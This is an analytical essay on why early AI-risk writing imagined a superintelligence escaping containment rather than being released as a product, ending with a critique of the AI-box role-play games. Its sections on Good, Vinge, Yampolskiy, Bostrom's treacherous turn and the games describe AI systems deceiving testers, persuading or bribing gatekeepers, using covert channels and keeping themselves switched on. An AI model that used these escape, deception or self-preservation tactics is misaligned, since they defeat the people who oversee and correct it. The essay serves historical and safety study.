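# Why Early Writing on AI Risk Pictured Escape from the Lab Rather Than Deployment

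## What escape and deployment mean

People were writing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence decades before anyone could buy access to a general-purpose AI model. Much of that early writing was about whether a machine far cleverer than its makers could get out of the laboratory it was locked in. Companies later built general-purpose models and released them as products. An *escape* happens when an AI system gets outside the limits its developer set, against the developer's wishes. *Deployment* happens when the developer deliberately puts a model to use, normally for outside customers.

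In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to humanity, posted a short dialogue on his website. One speaker proposes keeping a new AI in "sealed hardware" with a single channel to its original programmers until they are sure it is safe. The other replies that a "transhuman" AI, which thinks faster and better than a person, would talk the programmers into letting it out, even through a text-only terminal. The first speaker cannot imagine giving in, so they agree to try it in a private chat. One will play the AI and the other its gatekeeper, who gets $10 if the AI is still inside after two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI against two real opponents that year.

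On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its "dots" to subscribers on ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). A dot is an assistant that works across a customer's apps and looks for things to do before the customer asks. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) gave the example of a dot that notices a recently bought television selling for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. On the Enterprise plan, dots are on by default. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presented the launch as part of OpenAI's competition with a rival's assistant.

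A dot is less powerful than the transhuman mind of the dialogue, but it has from the start the connection to the outside that the gatekeeper of 2002 was there to withhold. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares look back on the change in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By their account, it was sceptics who assumed, fifteen years earlier, that any sensible developer would use a box. They write that laboratories now make "every effort to hook their AIs to the internet", and that the old debate seems quaint.

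### The vocabulary of the early picture

*Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than humans in almost every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition requires it to think better than people do in nearly every field of interest, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* uses this definition as the first premise in its critical reconstruction of his argument. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI rises from roughly human ability to that level. It may be sudden or gradual. According to pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Yudkowsky thought it could take days or even hours.

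Writers expected such speed because they imagined a *seed AI*, a hypothetical first program that could improve itself repeatedly until it became superintelligent. Each improvement would make the program better at finding the next one, and they called the resulting runaway process an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether people could build a seed AI with starting conditions that would make the explosion survivable.

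The process ends in a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. A catastrophe does not require a lead that large. For example, an AI that destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack would never have had one.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had several times heard people connect these terms in a summary of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's original paradigm, in which one project builds one AI that goes through an intelligence explosion by itself and thereby gains a decisive strategic advantage. This summary was circulating years later, so it is weaker evidence than what the two men wrote themselves. But it does explain why containment in the laboratory mattered so much, since if the story is right, the AI gains its decisive advantage before there is a product to sell.

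*Confinement*, or boxing, means keeping an AI system on isolated hardware or software with few channels to the outside. A similar practice, common today, is sandboxing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as restricting a system's ability to affect the external world directly, for instance by limiting its internet access or its permission to change files. The report adds that developers cannot always use sandboxing, because some applications have to act in the world to work.

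One early response was to design a machine that would be almost as useful when confined. An *oracle AI* only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, reviewed ways of controlling one and found that even this narrow design presented "considerable challenges". *Agents*, including Dots, are close to the opposite. They are models that use tools to take actions such as browsing, running code or sending email.

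A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause harm, by what route and under what conditions. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the only threat is that the machine itself, once clever enough, could cause harm through the person at the terminal. A threat model for a dot has to cover more. The customer may want to use it to do harm, which is called *misuse*. A stranger may plant instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agent may also make an expensive mistake with somebody's bank account. None of this requires the model to leave the place where its developer wanted to keep it.

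### Five routes into the world

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. An *API* is an interface that lets customers use a model while it stays on the developer's computers.

| Route | Who decides | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks out | Nobody at the company | Only while it still depends on computers the company controls |
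| People steal the weights | The thieves | No |
| The company serves the model through an API | The company, which can choose its customers | Largely, by cutting off access |
| The company publishes the weights | The company once, then everyone who downloads them | No |
| The company uses the model internally | The company, often unseen | In principle, if staff notice a problem |

What counts as an escape is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. In the 2002 dialogue, a person lets the machine out, but this is still an escape because the project had resolved to keep it in and the machine changed its keeper's mind. Whether anyone can reverse an escape depends on where the model runs. An agent that reaches the internet from inside a test, as several of OpenAI's did in 2026, may still be running on its developer's hardware, in which case the developer can switch it off. If a model had copied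 its own weights to computers elsewhere, the developer would have no such way to shut down those copies.

An escape is also different from a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, so a brief escape may not meet that definition. They also describe a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control of important functions erodes. This results from wide adoption and doesn't require a model to escape.

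A developer's only control over theft is how well it guards the file containing the model's weights. Stolen weights work just as published ones do, but at first only the thieves have them, and the developer may not know they were taken.

A company that deploys a model through an API keeps most of its control over it, and OpenAI gave that as a reason for choosing one. The company had published the full weights of its language model GPT-2 in stages, but it put the more capable GPT-3 behind an API in 2020, as OpenAI later recounted in a comment to a US government agency. At the time, OpenAI listed three reasons for selling access instead of open-sourcing its models, and the first was money. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, the company also called an API "inherently safer" than an open release "where access cannot be adjusted", and promised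 to cut off customers who used it for harassment or spam.

A company that cuts off a customer's API access still cannot take back the model outputs the customer already has. Those outputs can be used for distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, and that distillation can spread advanced abilities even from models whose weights are secret.

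*Open weights* are trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall them after release. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where no one is monitoring it. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are free for any use. A company can reverse its decision up to the middle of this range, where customers can adjust a model through an API, but not once they can download it.

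*Internal use* means that a developer runs a model inside the company, for research, coding or testing, whether or not it ever releases the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this "internal deployment", a term that can be confused with sales to customers. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" in most of them could cover more than a public or commercial release. They also expected the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that developed them, and some perhaps only there.

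The systems a company uses internally can be quite different from the ones its customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. A company can withdraw those permissions at any time, but it will find it harder to undo the work a system has already contributed to the company's next models. Outsiders are badly placed to ask for either. Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, California's SB 53 required developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks of internal use but set up no independent way to check them.

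The sealed machine in the early stories partly counts as internal use, because its makers were already using it, or at least testing it, privately. A model has to be running somewhere before it can escape. The early stories therefore describe internal use that ends in escape, and they leave out the two ways a company deliberately makes a model available to the public.

### Four claims

The complaint that early writers on AI risk prepared for the wrong event contains four claims, and the earlier claims can be true even if the later ones are false. "Early" here means up to about 2016, before companies sold general-purpose models.

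1. Early writers mostly pictured an escape.
2. Identifiable causes explain why they did.
3. The picture steered research.
4. Some dangers went neglected as a result.

The texts are the best evidence on the first claim because they show what writers published and how often. They are weaker evidence of what the writers thought. Some defenders of the work on oracle AI have since argued that everyone who did it well saw a confined machine as a way to give one careful project more time, and knew that confinement would not be enough once several organisations had such machines. But published papers on the subject discuss at length whether containment is feasible. The role-play tests can show only whether one person in a chat sometimes gets another to open an imaginary box. That is evidence of how reasonable the worry was, but hardly any evidence of how common it was. Yudkowsky called his own results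 "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The reasons early writers gave are the best evidence of why they pictured escape. A formal risk model can show whether the danger of escape follows from a given set of assumptions, but it cannot show that anyone pictured escape because of those assumptions.

The research record shows what people worked on and when, but not why. For the third claim, even the direction of the influence is disputed. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on a report by the think tank RAND, Yudkowsky's tests may have helped convince the young field that confining a superintelligence was a dead end and that researchers should work instead on alignment, which means giving AI systems aims that people would endorse. If that is right, a vivid picture of escape led researchers away from work on confinement.

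The fourth claim is the hardest to establish. Release records can show which routes companies chose, and incident records can show what harm followed, but neither can show whether anyone had overlooked the danger beforehand. Some writers had considered misuse and ranked it low. In *Should AI Be Open?*, a personal essay of December 2015 that the Future of Life Institute reposted, the blogger Scott Alexander recommends responding to the news that "Dr. Evil" is using a superintelligent AI by choosing to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any human control over the first superintelligence is more than people have a right to expect. That judgement about priorities could be mistaken without being an oversight. Incident records also include the breakouts of 2026, which can show that models do get out of laboratories, a part of the early picture that a history of product launches would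 miss.

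## How the early texts described the danger

Histories of AI risk repeatedly cite eight works published between 1960 and 2014, so this section uses them to check whether early writers mostly pictured an escape. It compares where the machine is when the danger begins, who or what lets it act, and which step turns the danger into harm. Five of the eight works confine the machine at some point. The two oldest do not, and neither does the central scenario of Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter, published six years after his dialogue about sealed hardware.

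### Machines already at work

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can do only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere with it. One of his examples was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Such machines, he wrote, "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". The word "escape" is milder here than in later writing. The program stayed where it was and did the job its programmer gave it, but in ways the programmer did not foresee.

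Wiener was mainly worried about speed. Even if people can understand everything a machine does, they may understand it too late. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him. A country might likewise use a learning machine to decide when to press the button in a "push-button war". The machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

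An off switch doesn't solve this, because the person at the switch also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand, because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. If nobody could interrupt a machine in time, Wiener's remedy was to make quite sure before starting it that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". In all these cases the owner lets the machine act on its first day, by giving it the job. The only character in the article who starts out confined is the genie of the *Arabian Nights*, and a fisherman frees it by breaking the seal.

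The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", his term for what later writers called a superintelligence. Such a machine would design better machines, setting off an intelligence explosion. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

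Good expected the machine to provide the instructions for controlling it. He doesn't say where it would be, who would be in charge of it, or what would happen if it weren't docile. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but hadn't pursued its most disturbing consequences.

In 1970, Good responded to the proposal that people stand ready to cut the machine's power. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, 2012) reprints the passage in a timeline of early ideas. Good wrote that the machine could recommend who should operate it, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. This machine is a trusted adviser from the start. It uses its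 influence over people to stay switched on, while the AI in Yudkowsky's dialogue uses the same ability to escape.

### The locked machine

The first of these texts to discuss confining a machine is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such minds with rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge thought this "intrinsically impractical". He first considered physical barriers, comparing the machine to a person confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that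 would incidentally lead to freedom.

At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's life take about five minutes of the masters'. The prisoner could spend months on every sentence but would have very few chances to deliver one, and the thought experiment gives no reason why the masters must act on what they read. It makes escape easy to imagine but doesn't show that escape is nearly certain. Vinge also classed a human-like mind running faster as the weak kind of superhuman mind, and thought the strong kind would differ from people far more profoundly.

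Vinge's objection to rules depends on people choosing to build unrestricted machines, not on a machine escaping. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than the "unfettered versions", so competition between people would favour the more dangerous ones. He took the same view of laws against building such machines, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first.

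Vinge also considered routes other than AI in a laboratory. Large computer networks, along with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity, or people might become so closely linked to computers that they themselves counted as superhuman. He thought the internet, used as a combined human and machine tool, might bring on the singularity before anything else did. A mind that arose from a worldwide network would already be outside the laboratory. Although people mostly remember the house, Vinge therefore gives at least two answers to the question of where the machine is.

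### A mistake about the machine's aims

Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2006, and it came out in 2008 as a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. It begins with overconfidence rather than containment, the subject of his role-play tests. Few people would knowingly press a button that would destroy the world, he wrote, but they might press it if they were sure it did something else. He argued that the obvious path to catastrophe is for researchers to assemble a working AI out of parts they don't deeply understand and believe without good reason that it will be friendly.

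He illustrated this with a story about the US Army, which he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts another 100 photographs without error. The Pentagon tries it and finds that it does no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

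Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to value it. During development, the AI can produce smiles only by doing things that please people. Once it is far more capable, it might satisfy the same learned rule by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The AI can pass its tests without deceiving anyone, but those tests don't show how it will behave with powers it gains later.

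The chapter also describes how such a machine might gain physical power. The machine works out how proteins fold, orders custom molecules from laboratories by email and courier, and gets somebody to mix them into a crude nanotechnology that can build better versions of itself. Yudkowsky imagined that this would take about a week. The AI has an internet connection from the start, and he doesn't explain who gave it one. He asks the reader to picture human civilisation, rather than the AI, shut in a box and able to affect the world outside only through extremely slow mechanical arms, to show how slow human speed would seem to a fast machine.

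On this view, confinement would be at best a secondary defence. Developers cannot count on monitoring or rewriting a superhuman AI against its will, so the "indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt you". That conclusion depends little on whether the danger begins in a laboratory or in a product, which may be why the chapter is so vague about where it begins.

### Confinement as a research problem

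Between 2009 and 2012, several academics studied how to confine an AI as a problem in its own right. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke about it at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. *The Leakproof Singularity* (2009), a blog report on the talk, lists his four rules: create AI inside simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", give the inhabitants no input from outside, and go slowly. In the film *The Matrix*, taking a red pill reveals that the world is a simulation. People would watch the simulation, but the minds inside must not see how people reacted, since they could use that knowledge to persuade people to release them. One reader, Martin Budden, replied that keeping an intelligence in a cage, however gilded, was repugnant.

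In *The Singularity* (2010), his paper based on the talk, Chalmers conceded that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because an AI is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them somehow. Even watching it lets information out. He therefore cared most about information leaking in. He thought the restrictions might hold while the systems were still modest and people were studying them, but would almost certainly fail against a superintelligence that wanted to leave. The danger he described was that a mind with values unlike ours would escape its simulation and compete with us.

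Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answered Chalmers with *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). He took his central term, the "confinement problem", from computer security. Butler Lampson had used it in 1973 for the problem of a customer who runs someone else's program on a shared computer and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass on the customer's data. Even with the obvious outputs closed, the program could vary how heavily it uses the processor, and another program on the same machine could read those variations as a code. Security engineers call this a covert channel.

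Yampolskiy applied the idea to a machine that tries to escape. His AI confinement problem is to keep an intelligent system in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside through ordinary or covert channels unless a "confinement authority" approves. He expected the system to try bribes and threats as well as technical tricks. At its strictest, his protocol only lets the machine choose from a list of answers, and only to questions that people could eventually have answered themselves. He hoped the protocol would delay harm while still letting people benefit from the machine, but he did not promise that it would prevent harm.

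The original confinement problem came from ordinary commercial computing, where a customer using a program had reason to distrust its owner. Yampolskiy recast the problem as one of a prisoner and a guard, and assumed that the guard wanted to keep the AI confined. A guard who preferred to sell access to the AI could approve every exchange without violating the protocol.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in *Thinking inside the box*, their 2012 paper on oracle AI, that developers should always use physical barriers, but that barriers alone would not make an oracle safe. They judged the other methods they examined to be insufficient or to carry dangers of their own. An oracle has to influence people to be useful, so it can do harm without leaving its computer if it gives an answer that manipulates its reader or one that leads to disaster when somebody acts on it.

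Even so, the paper ends more hopefully. It argues that keeping an oracle contained and getting accurate answers from it are strictly simpler problems than making a general AI safe. Confinement also lets developers restrict what the machine learns and reset it between questions. The paper therefore sees grounds for steering research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles, and suggests that humanity might survive creating superhuman AI.

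Readers could easily take that ending to mean that successful confinement would be enough. It compares two technical problems and draws its hopeful conclusion on the condition that somebody solves the easier one. That conclusion doesn't account for a second project building an unconfined system, or for the oracle's owner asking it for a weapon. A company could also solve the containment problem perfectly and then connect the machine to the internet because customers would pay for it.

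The paper does not claim that confinement is enough, and it spends far more space on how confinement fails. It compares methods of control for a developer who wants control, which is a reasonable subject for one paper. But a reader who started from that conclusion would look for better boxes and have little reason to ask who might decide against using one.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) outlines an AI takeover that includes a classic escape. A project's seed AI goes through an intelligence explosion and then plans in secret. If it is on an isolated computer, it may persuade its gatekeepers to give it an internet connection, or hack its way out. It hides its goals until it is strong enough to act openly.

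Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom describes developers who test an AI in a sandbox and release it only if it behaves in a friendly and cooperative way. He objects that an unfriendly AI would behave that way too if it understood its situation, because getting out would help it achieve its goals, whatever they were. It would behave well while it was weak, and increasingly so as it got smarter, until it was strong enough to strike without warning. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the *treacherous turn*.

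The argument depends heavily on how well the AI can deceive its developers. Suppose they start out thinking it as likely as not that their AI is friendly, and that a friendly AI would pass every test. If a deceptive AI would also pass every test, a thousand passes would not change their confidence. If it failed one test in a hundred on average, a hundred passes in a row would raise their confidence to about 73%, and a thousand would raise it to nearly 100%. The argument therefore needs an AI that deceives almost flawlessly while it is still too weak to do without its developers' trust. That is a strong requirement, but it is much easier to meet if the developers use only a few similar tests.

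Bostrom also explained how sensible people might come to trust such tests. In his story, AI has been in everyday use for years, and accidents with driverless vehicles and military drones have become rarer as the software has improved. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Industries with a lot of money at stake agree, and those who warned of danger have been wrong before. When a project finally has a seed AI that behaves perfectly in its sandbox, letting it out looks like the next step in a long run of successes.

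Unlike the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bostrom's developers had planned all along to release an AI that passed their test. They carry out that plan on false evidence, because the AI has deceived them. Better containment would not help them, since they release the AI by choice.

*Superintelligence* also has an example similar to Wiener's bottle factory, in which the AI is already in use before anything goes wrong. A company puts an AI in charge of a factory, with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the AI starts turning the Earth into paperclips.

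### The answers side by side

| Text | Where is the machine when the danger begins? | Who or what lets it act? | Which step turns danger into harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | At work, for instance in a factory | The owner who gives it the job | It pursues the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop it |
| Good, 1965 | Unstated | Its makers, who want its inventions | Unstated, but it would have to stop being docile |
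| Vinge, 1993 | In confinement, or already spread across networks | Keepers who take its advice, or rivals who build freer versions | Progress runs away beyond human control |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | In development, then online | Builders who wrongly think it friendly | It builds its own tools for reshaping the world |
| Chalmers, 2010 | In a simulated world | Observers it learns to manipulate | It enters our world with values unlike ours |
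| Yampolskiy, 2012 | On a sealed computer | A guard it wins over, or a covert channel | It communicates without permission |
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012 | In a box, answering questions | The people who put questions to it | Somebody believes or acts on a harmful answer |
| Bostrom, 2014: takeover | On a project's own computers | Gatekeepers it persuades, or a security flaw | It prepares in secret, then strikes |
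| Bostrom, 2014: treacherous turn | In a test environment | Developers who trust its test results | It stops cooperating once it is strong |

The second column supports the claim that early writers mostly pictured an escape, but mainly for the later texts. Every work in the table from 2010 onwards describes a confined machine. These works are not independent evidence, though, because Yampolskiy was replying to Chalmers, and Bostrom co-wrote the oracle paper two years before his own book came out. Two of the works are also about confinement, so we would expect them to discuss it.

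The third column almost always includes a person. Hacking and covert channels appear as alternatives, but usually somebody gives the machine a job, believes what it tells them or accepts a test result. That is closer to deployment than the image of a breakout suggests. These writers rarely describe a person who connects a machine to the world without being fooled, because that is the business plan. Vinge's remark about rivals and unfettered versions comes closest.

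### Limits of this evidence

People chose this canon in hindsight, and those who search old texts for the origins of current ideas tend to find current ideas. Muehlhauser gathered what he considered significant new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, dating from 1863, when Samuel Butler called for the destruction of all machines, to 1993. At the time he ran the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He did not list Wiener's article among his references, although it had appeared in *Science*. His last dated entry is Vinge on confinement, which stops after the prisoner in the house and before the passage on competition. Muehlhauser wrote in the comments that he had hoped to find a good idea he hadn't seen elsewhere, but had found none.

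Good has also been quoted selectively. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, from the same institute under its later name, ends its extract with his claim about the last invention people need ever make, and omits his condition that the machine be docile. An article on Gizmodo noted that people who quote the passage usually leave out both that condition and Good's opening line about survival.

Works outside the usual list can describe the danger quite differently. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article in the magazine of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, takes an example from the novel *Colossus*, in which the machine's job is to manage American nuclear weapons. Even Muehlhauser's timeline includes a 1966 passage by a writer named Cade, who expected any nation able to build a superhuman machine to use it for major policy decisions. In Cade's view, restricting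 the machine's data would make its decisions worse, but removing the restrictions would give it control of the nation. Cade thought nations would have to accept "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by others that had done so. If the usual list were built around Wiener, Cade and *Colossus*, early writers would seem to have worried mostly about machines in government service.

Much of the early discussion also took place on a mailing list of the extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. According to Muehlhauser, many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published had first come up there, and the list's earliest years are not public. The published texts may therefore be a poor guide to what people commonly discussed.

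A vivid example is also not a forecast. Vinge described the house to answer Drexler, and the passage does not show that he expected developers to lock their machines up. Someone who thought nobody would use a box could have made the same argument, because if the strictest precaution fails, the weaker ones fail too. Yudkowsky wrote that his week-long path to nanotechnology was only something he had thought of, and that a faster mind might find a better one. He also reminded readers that every added detail makes a story less likely to be true, even though people tend to judge the detailed version more likely.

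## The AI-box role-play tests

Nobody had built a superintelligence, so it was hard to check whether one could talk its way out of confinement. Yudkowsky looked for evidence by playing the machine himself. On July 6, 2002, he announced two games in a mailing-list post titled *AI-Box Experiments*. The next day, he told a doubtful reader that he meant to prove wrong the people who, like the first speaker in his dialogue, could not imagine giving in.

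### The two games of 2002

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell, and in July he played it against David McFadzean. He agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI in its box, but both let it out. Yudkowsky recalled that the second game took around four hours. The gatekeeper had to listen for only two, so McFadzean kept talking long after he could have stopped. By Yudkowsky's account, McFadzean knew beforehand that Russell had lost and still could not imagine anything that even a transhuman AI could say to make him give in.

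The players had agreed on just two rules, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game, as a guide for future ones. He says he had voluntarily followed the rules for the AI's side both times, and wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

### The protocol

The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper chooses to let the AI go. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. The AI may lie and may promise anything within the story, but the person playing it may not offer the other player real money or favours.

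Gatekeepers may resist however they like, including by ignoring logic, dropping out of character or repeatedly refusing, but they must stay in the conversation for the minimum time. They may not threaten to destroy the hardware if the AI argues for its freedom. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer has to accept the AI player's word that it has supplied one, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper alone has the authority and the physical means to release the AI, and may not consult friends or a committee. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree.

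Some of these rules make up for abilities that a human player lacks. For example, the person playing the AI can't produce a real cure for cancer, so the players pretend. But the AI player also decides what the gatekeeper finds when testing the cure or reading the machine's source code, because the AI in the protocol is advanced enough to rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. Since the games assume that inspection fails, they cannot show whether inspecting a real machine would expose its lies. They test whether a gatekeeper's stubbornness is enough to keep the AI contained.

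Michael Wiik, the doubtful reader on the mailing list, objected that an AI player who is free to lie might also lie about accepting the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper settles every dispute about the rules and must personally announce the AI's release. An AI player could cheat only with the gatekeeper's consent.

### The later games

After the first two games, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He thought they were curious rather than convinced that no AI could do it, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, saying he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

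Releasing the AI cost the gatekeeper $10 or $20 in the 2002 games, but it could cost thousands in the later ones. The one gatekeeper who still released the AI had planned to ignore the money, and later doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious outside reason to win. The higher stakes plausibly explain the losses, but five games are too few to confirm this. If the stakes had made no difference and Yudkowsky's three wins had fallen at random among the five games, he would still have had a 30% chance of winning both low-stakes games.

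Justin Corwin played the AI in a much longer series of 26 games. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* page, Corwin approached his gatekeepers and set no time limit, while Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. The page gives only a combined result for the two men, who won release "on many - but not all" occasions. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a later version of the entry by Bloom and Multicore, repeats the phrase and gives no separate figure for Corwin. With that figure, his series would be more useful than Yudkowsky's, because people who have not volunteered are less likely to have a special interest in the result.

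| Series | Games | Releases | Gatekeepers | Time | Cost of releasing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | Supporters of boxing who approached him | At least two hours | $10 and $20 |
| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | 1 | People who offered him money | At least two hours | Up to thousands of dollars |
| Corwin | 26 | No exact count | People he approached | No limit | Not stated |

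Other enthusiasts have played since, with mixed results. In 2013, Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* described a victory as the AI and proposed changes to Yudkowsky's rules. To find out whether the win was skill or luck, Tuxedage then played the two highest-bidding challengers and lost to both. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. The gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 for letting the AI out. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes another loss as the AI, to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

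### What the results can show

The 2002 games were aimed at the claim that nobody could ever talk a determined person into opening the box. A single honest release would refute that claim, so two cases were enough. The games provide little evidence of how often a release would happen, partly because of who played. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated a box for a transhuman AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded. These people had publicly committed themselves to resisting, but they also took superintelligence seriously and might have found the AI's promises and threats more gripping than most people would.

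In the forum discussion *AI in a box*, Arepo (2011) suspected that this policy selected for people who sympathised with Yudkowsky, and passed on a friend's guess about how he might have exploited that. He could have asked gatekeepers who feared AI to let him out because their surprising defeat would warn the world. A real AI could not use that argument, because its release would be a disaster rather than a warning. DanielLC replied that this would have required Yudkowsky and every gatekeeper to be dishonest. Yudkowsky himself hinted that he had used no special trick and had done it "the hard way". His two expensive losses also make it less likely that he had arranged the wins.

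The transcripts would settle much of this, but Yudkowsky has kept them secret. He explained in July 2002 that people who read them would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and go on believing themselves safe. Many readers believe they could resist anyway. In the comments on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, an account of a later game, one reader offered to play gatekeeper and stake at least $10,000 against $1,000. Secrecy has not changed such readers' minds, and it has left everyone else unable to tell which arguments worked or whether a real machine could have used them.

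The wins are also better known than the losses. Yudkowsky's page with the protocol lists only the two games of 2002, and Arepo, writing nine years later, knew of no others. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, still presents the games as validation of the worry about persuasive machines. It describes Yudkowsky as "often able" to win his release; his full record is three wins in five games.

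No AI took part in these games. The argument for applying their results to real machines is that if a person can sometimes talk the gatekeeper into letting the AI out, a far more persuasive machine should succeed more often. This makes the wins more informative than the losses, since a human player's failure is little evidence that a superintelligence would fail.

Researchers can now test part of the argument directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four preregistered experiments that randomly assigned people to chat with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep the human persuaders from using AI-written text. The AI models were more persuasive than the human experts, so the claim that a machine could out-persuade a human now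 rests on measurement as well as intuition. However, a stranger in an online study differs greatly from a guard who has resolved in advance to refuse one particular request.

### One guard or an institution

A different objection is that nobody sensible would let one person decide whether to release the AI. In July 2002 Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the 2012 paper on oracle AI, suggested that a group might play the gatekeeper and that the story should give the group a stronger motive to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky was interested but warned that role-playing would follow different rules. Both sides should have a fair chance in a role-playing game, whereas "the AI has no chance" would have been a legitimate result of his experiment. On his own page, he suggests several versions with committees for others to try.

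Sandberg later took up the point in *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on the forum of the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, where he posted as Arenamontanus. A colleague of his had offered real prisoners as a counterexample, since many presumably argue for their release but very few get out by arguing with a guard. A prison can punish disloyal guards and have other people check their decisions, so getting a prison to release someone can be much harder than persuading any one member of its staff. Byzantine Laser, who had started the discussion, proposed that people with little or no contact with the machine should control its links to the outside. Another user pointed out that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without holding the keys to their cells.

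This is a strong objection to the design of the games. If release required three guards to agree, and each independently gave in 60% of the time, which was Yudkowsky's overall success rate, all three would give in only about 22% of the time. Real colleagues would not decide independently, though. An argument that works on one may work on the others, and a guard who has changed sides can help persuade the rest.

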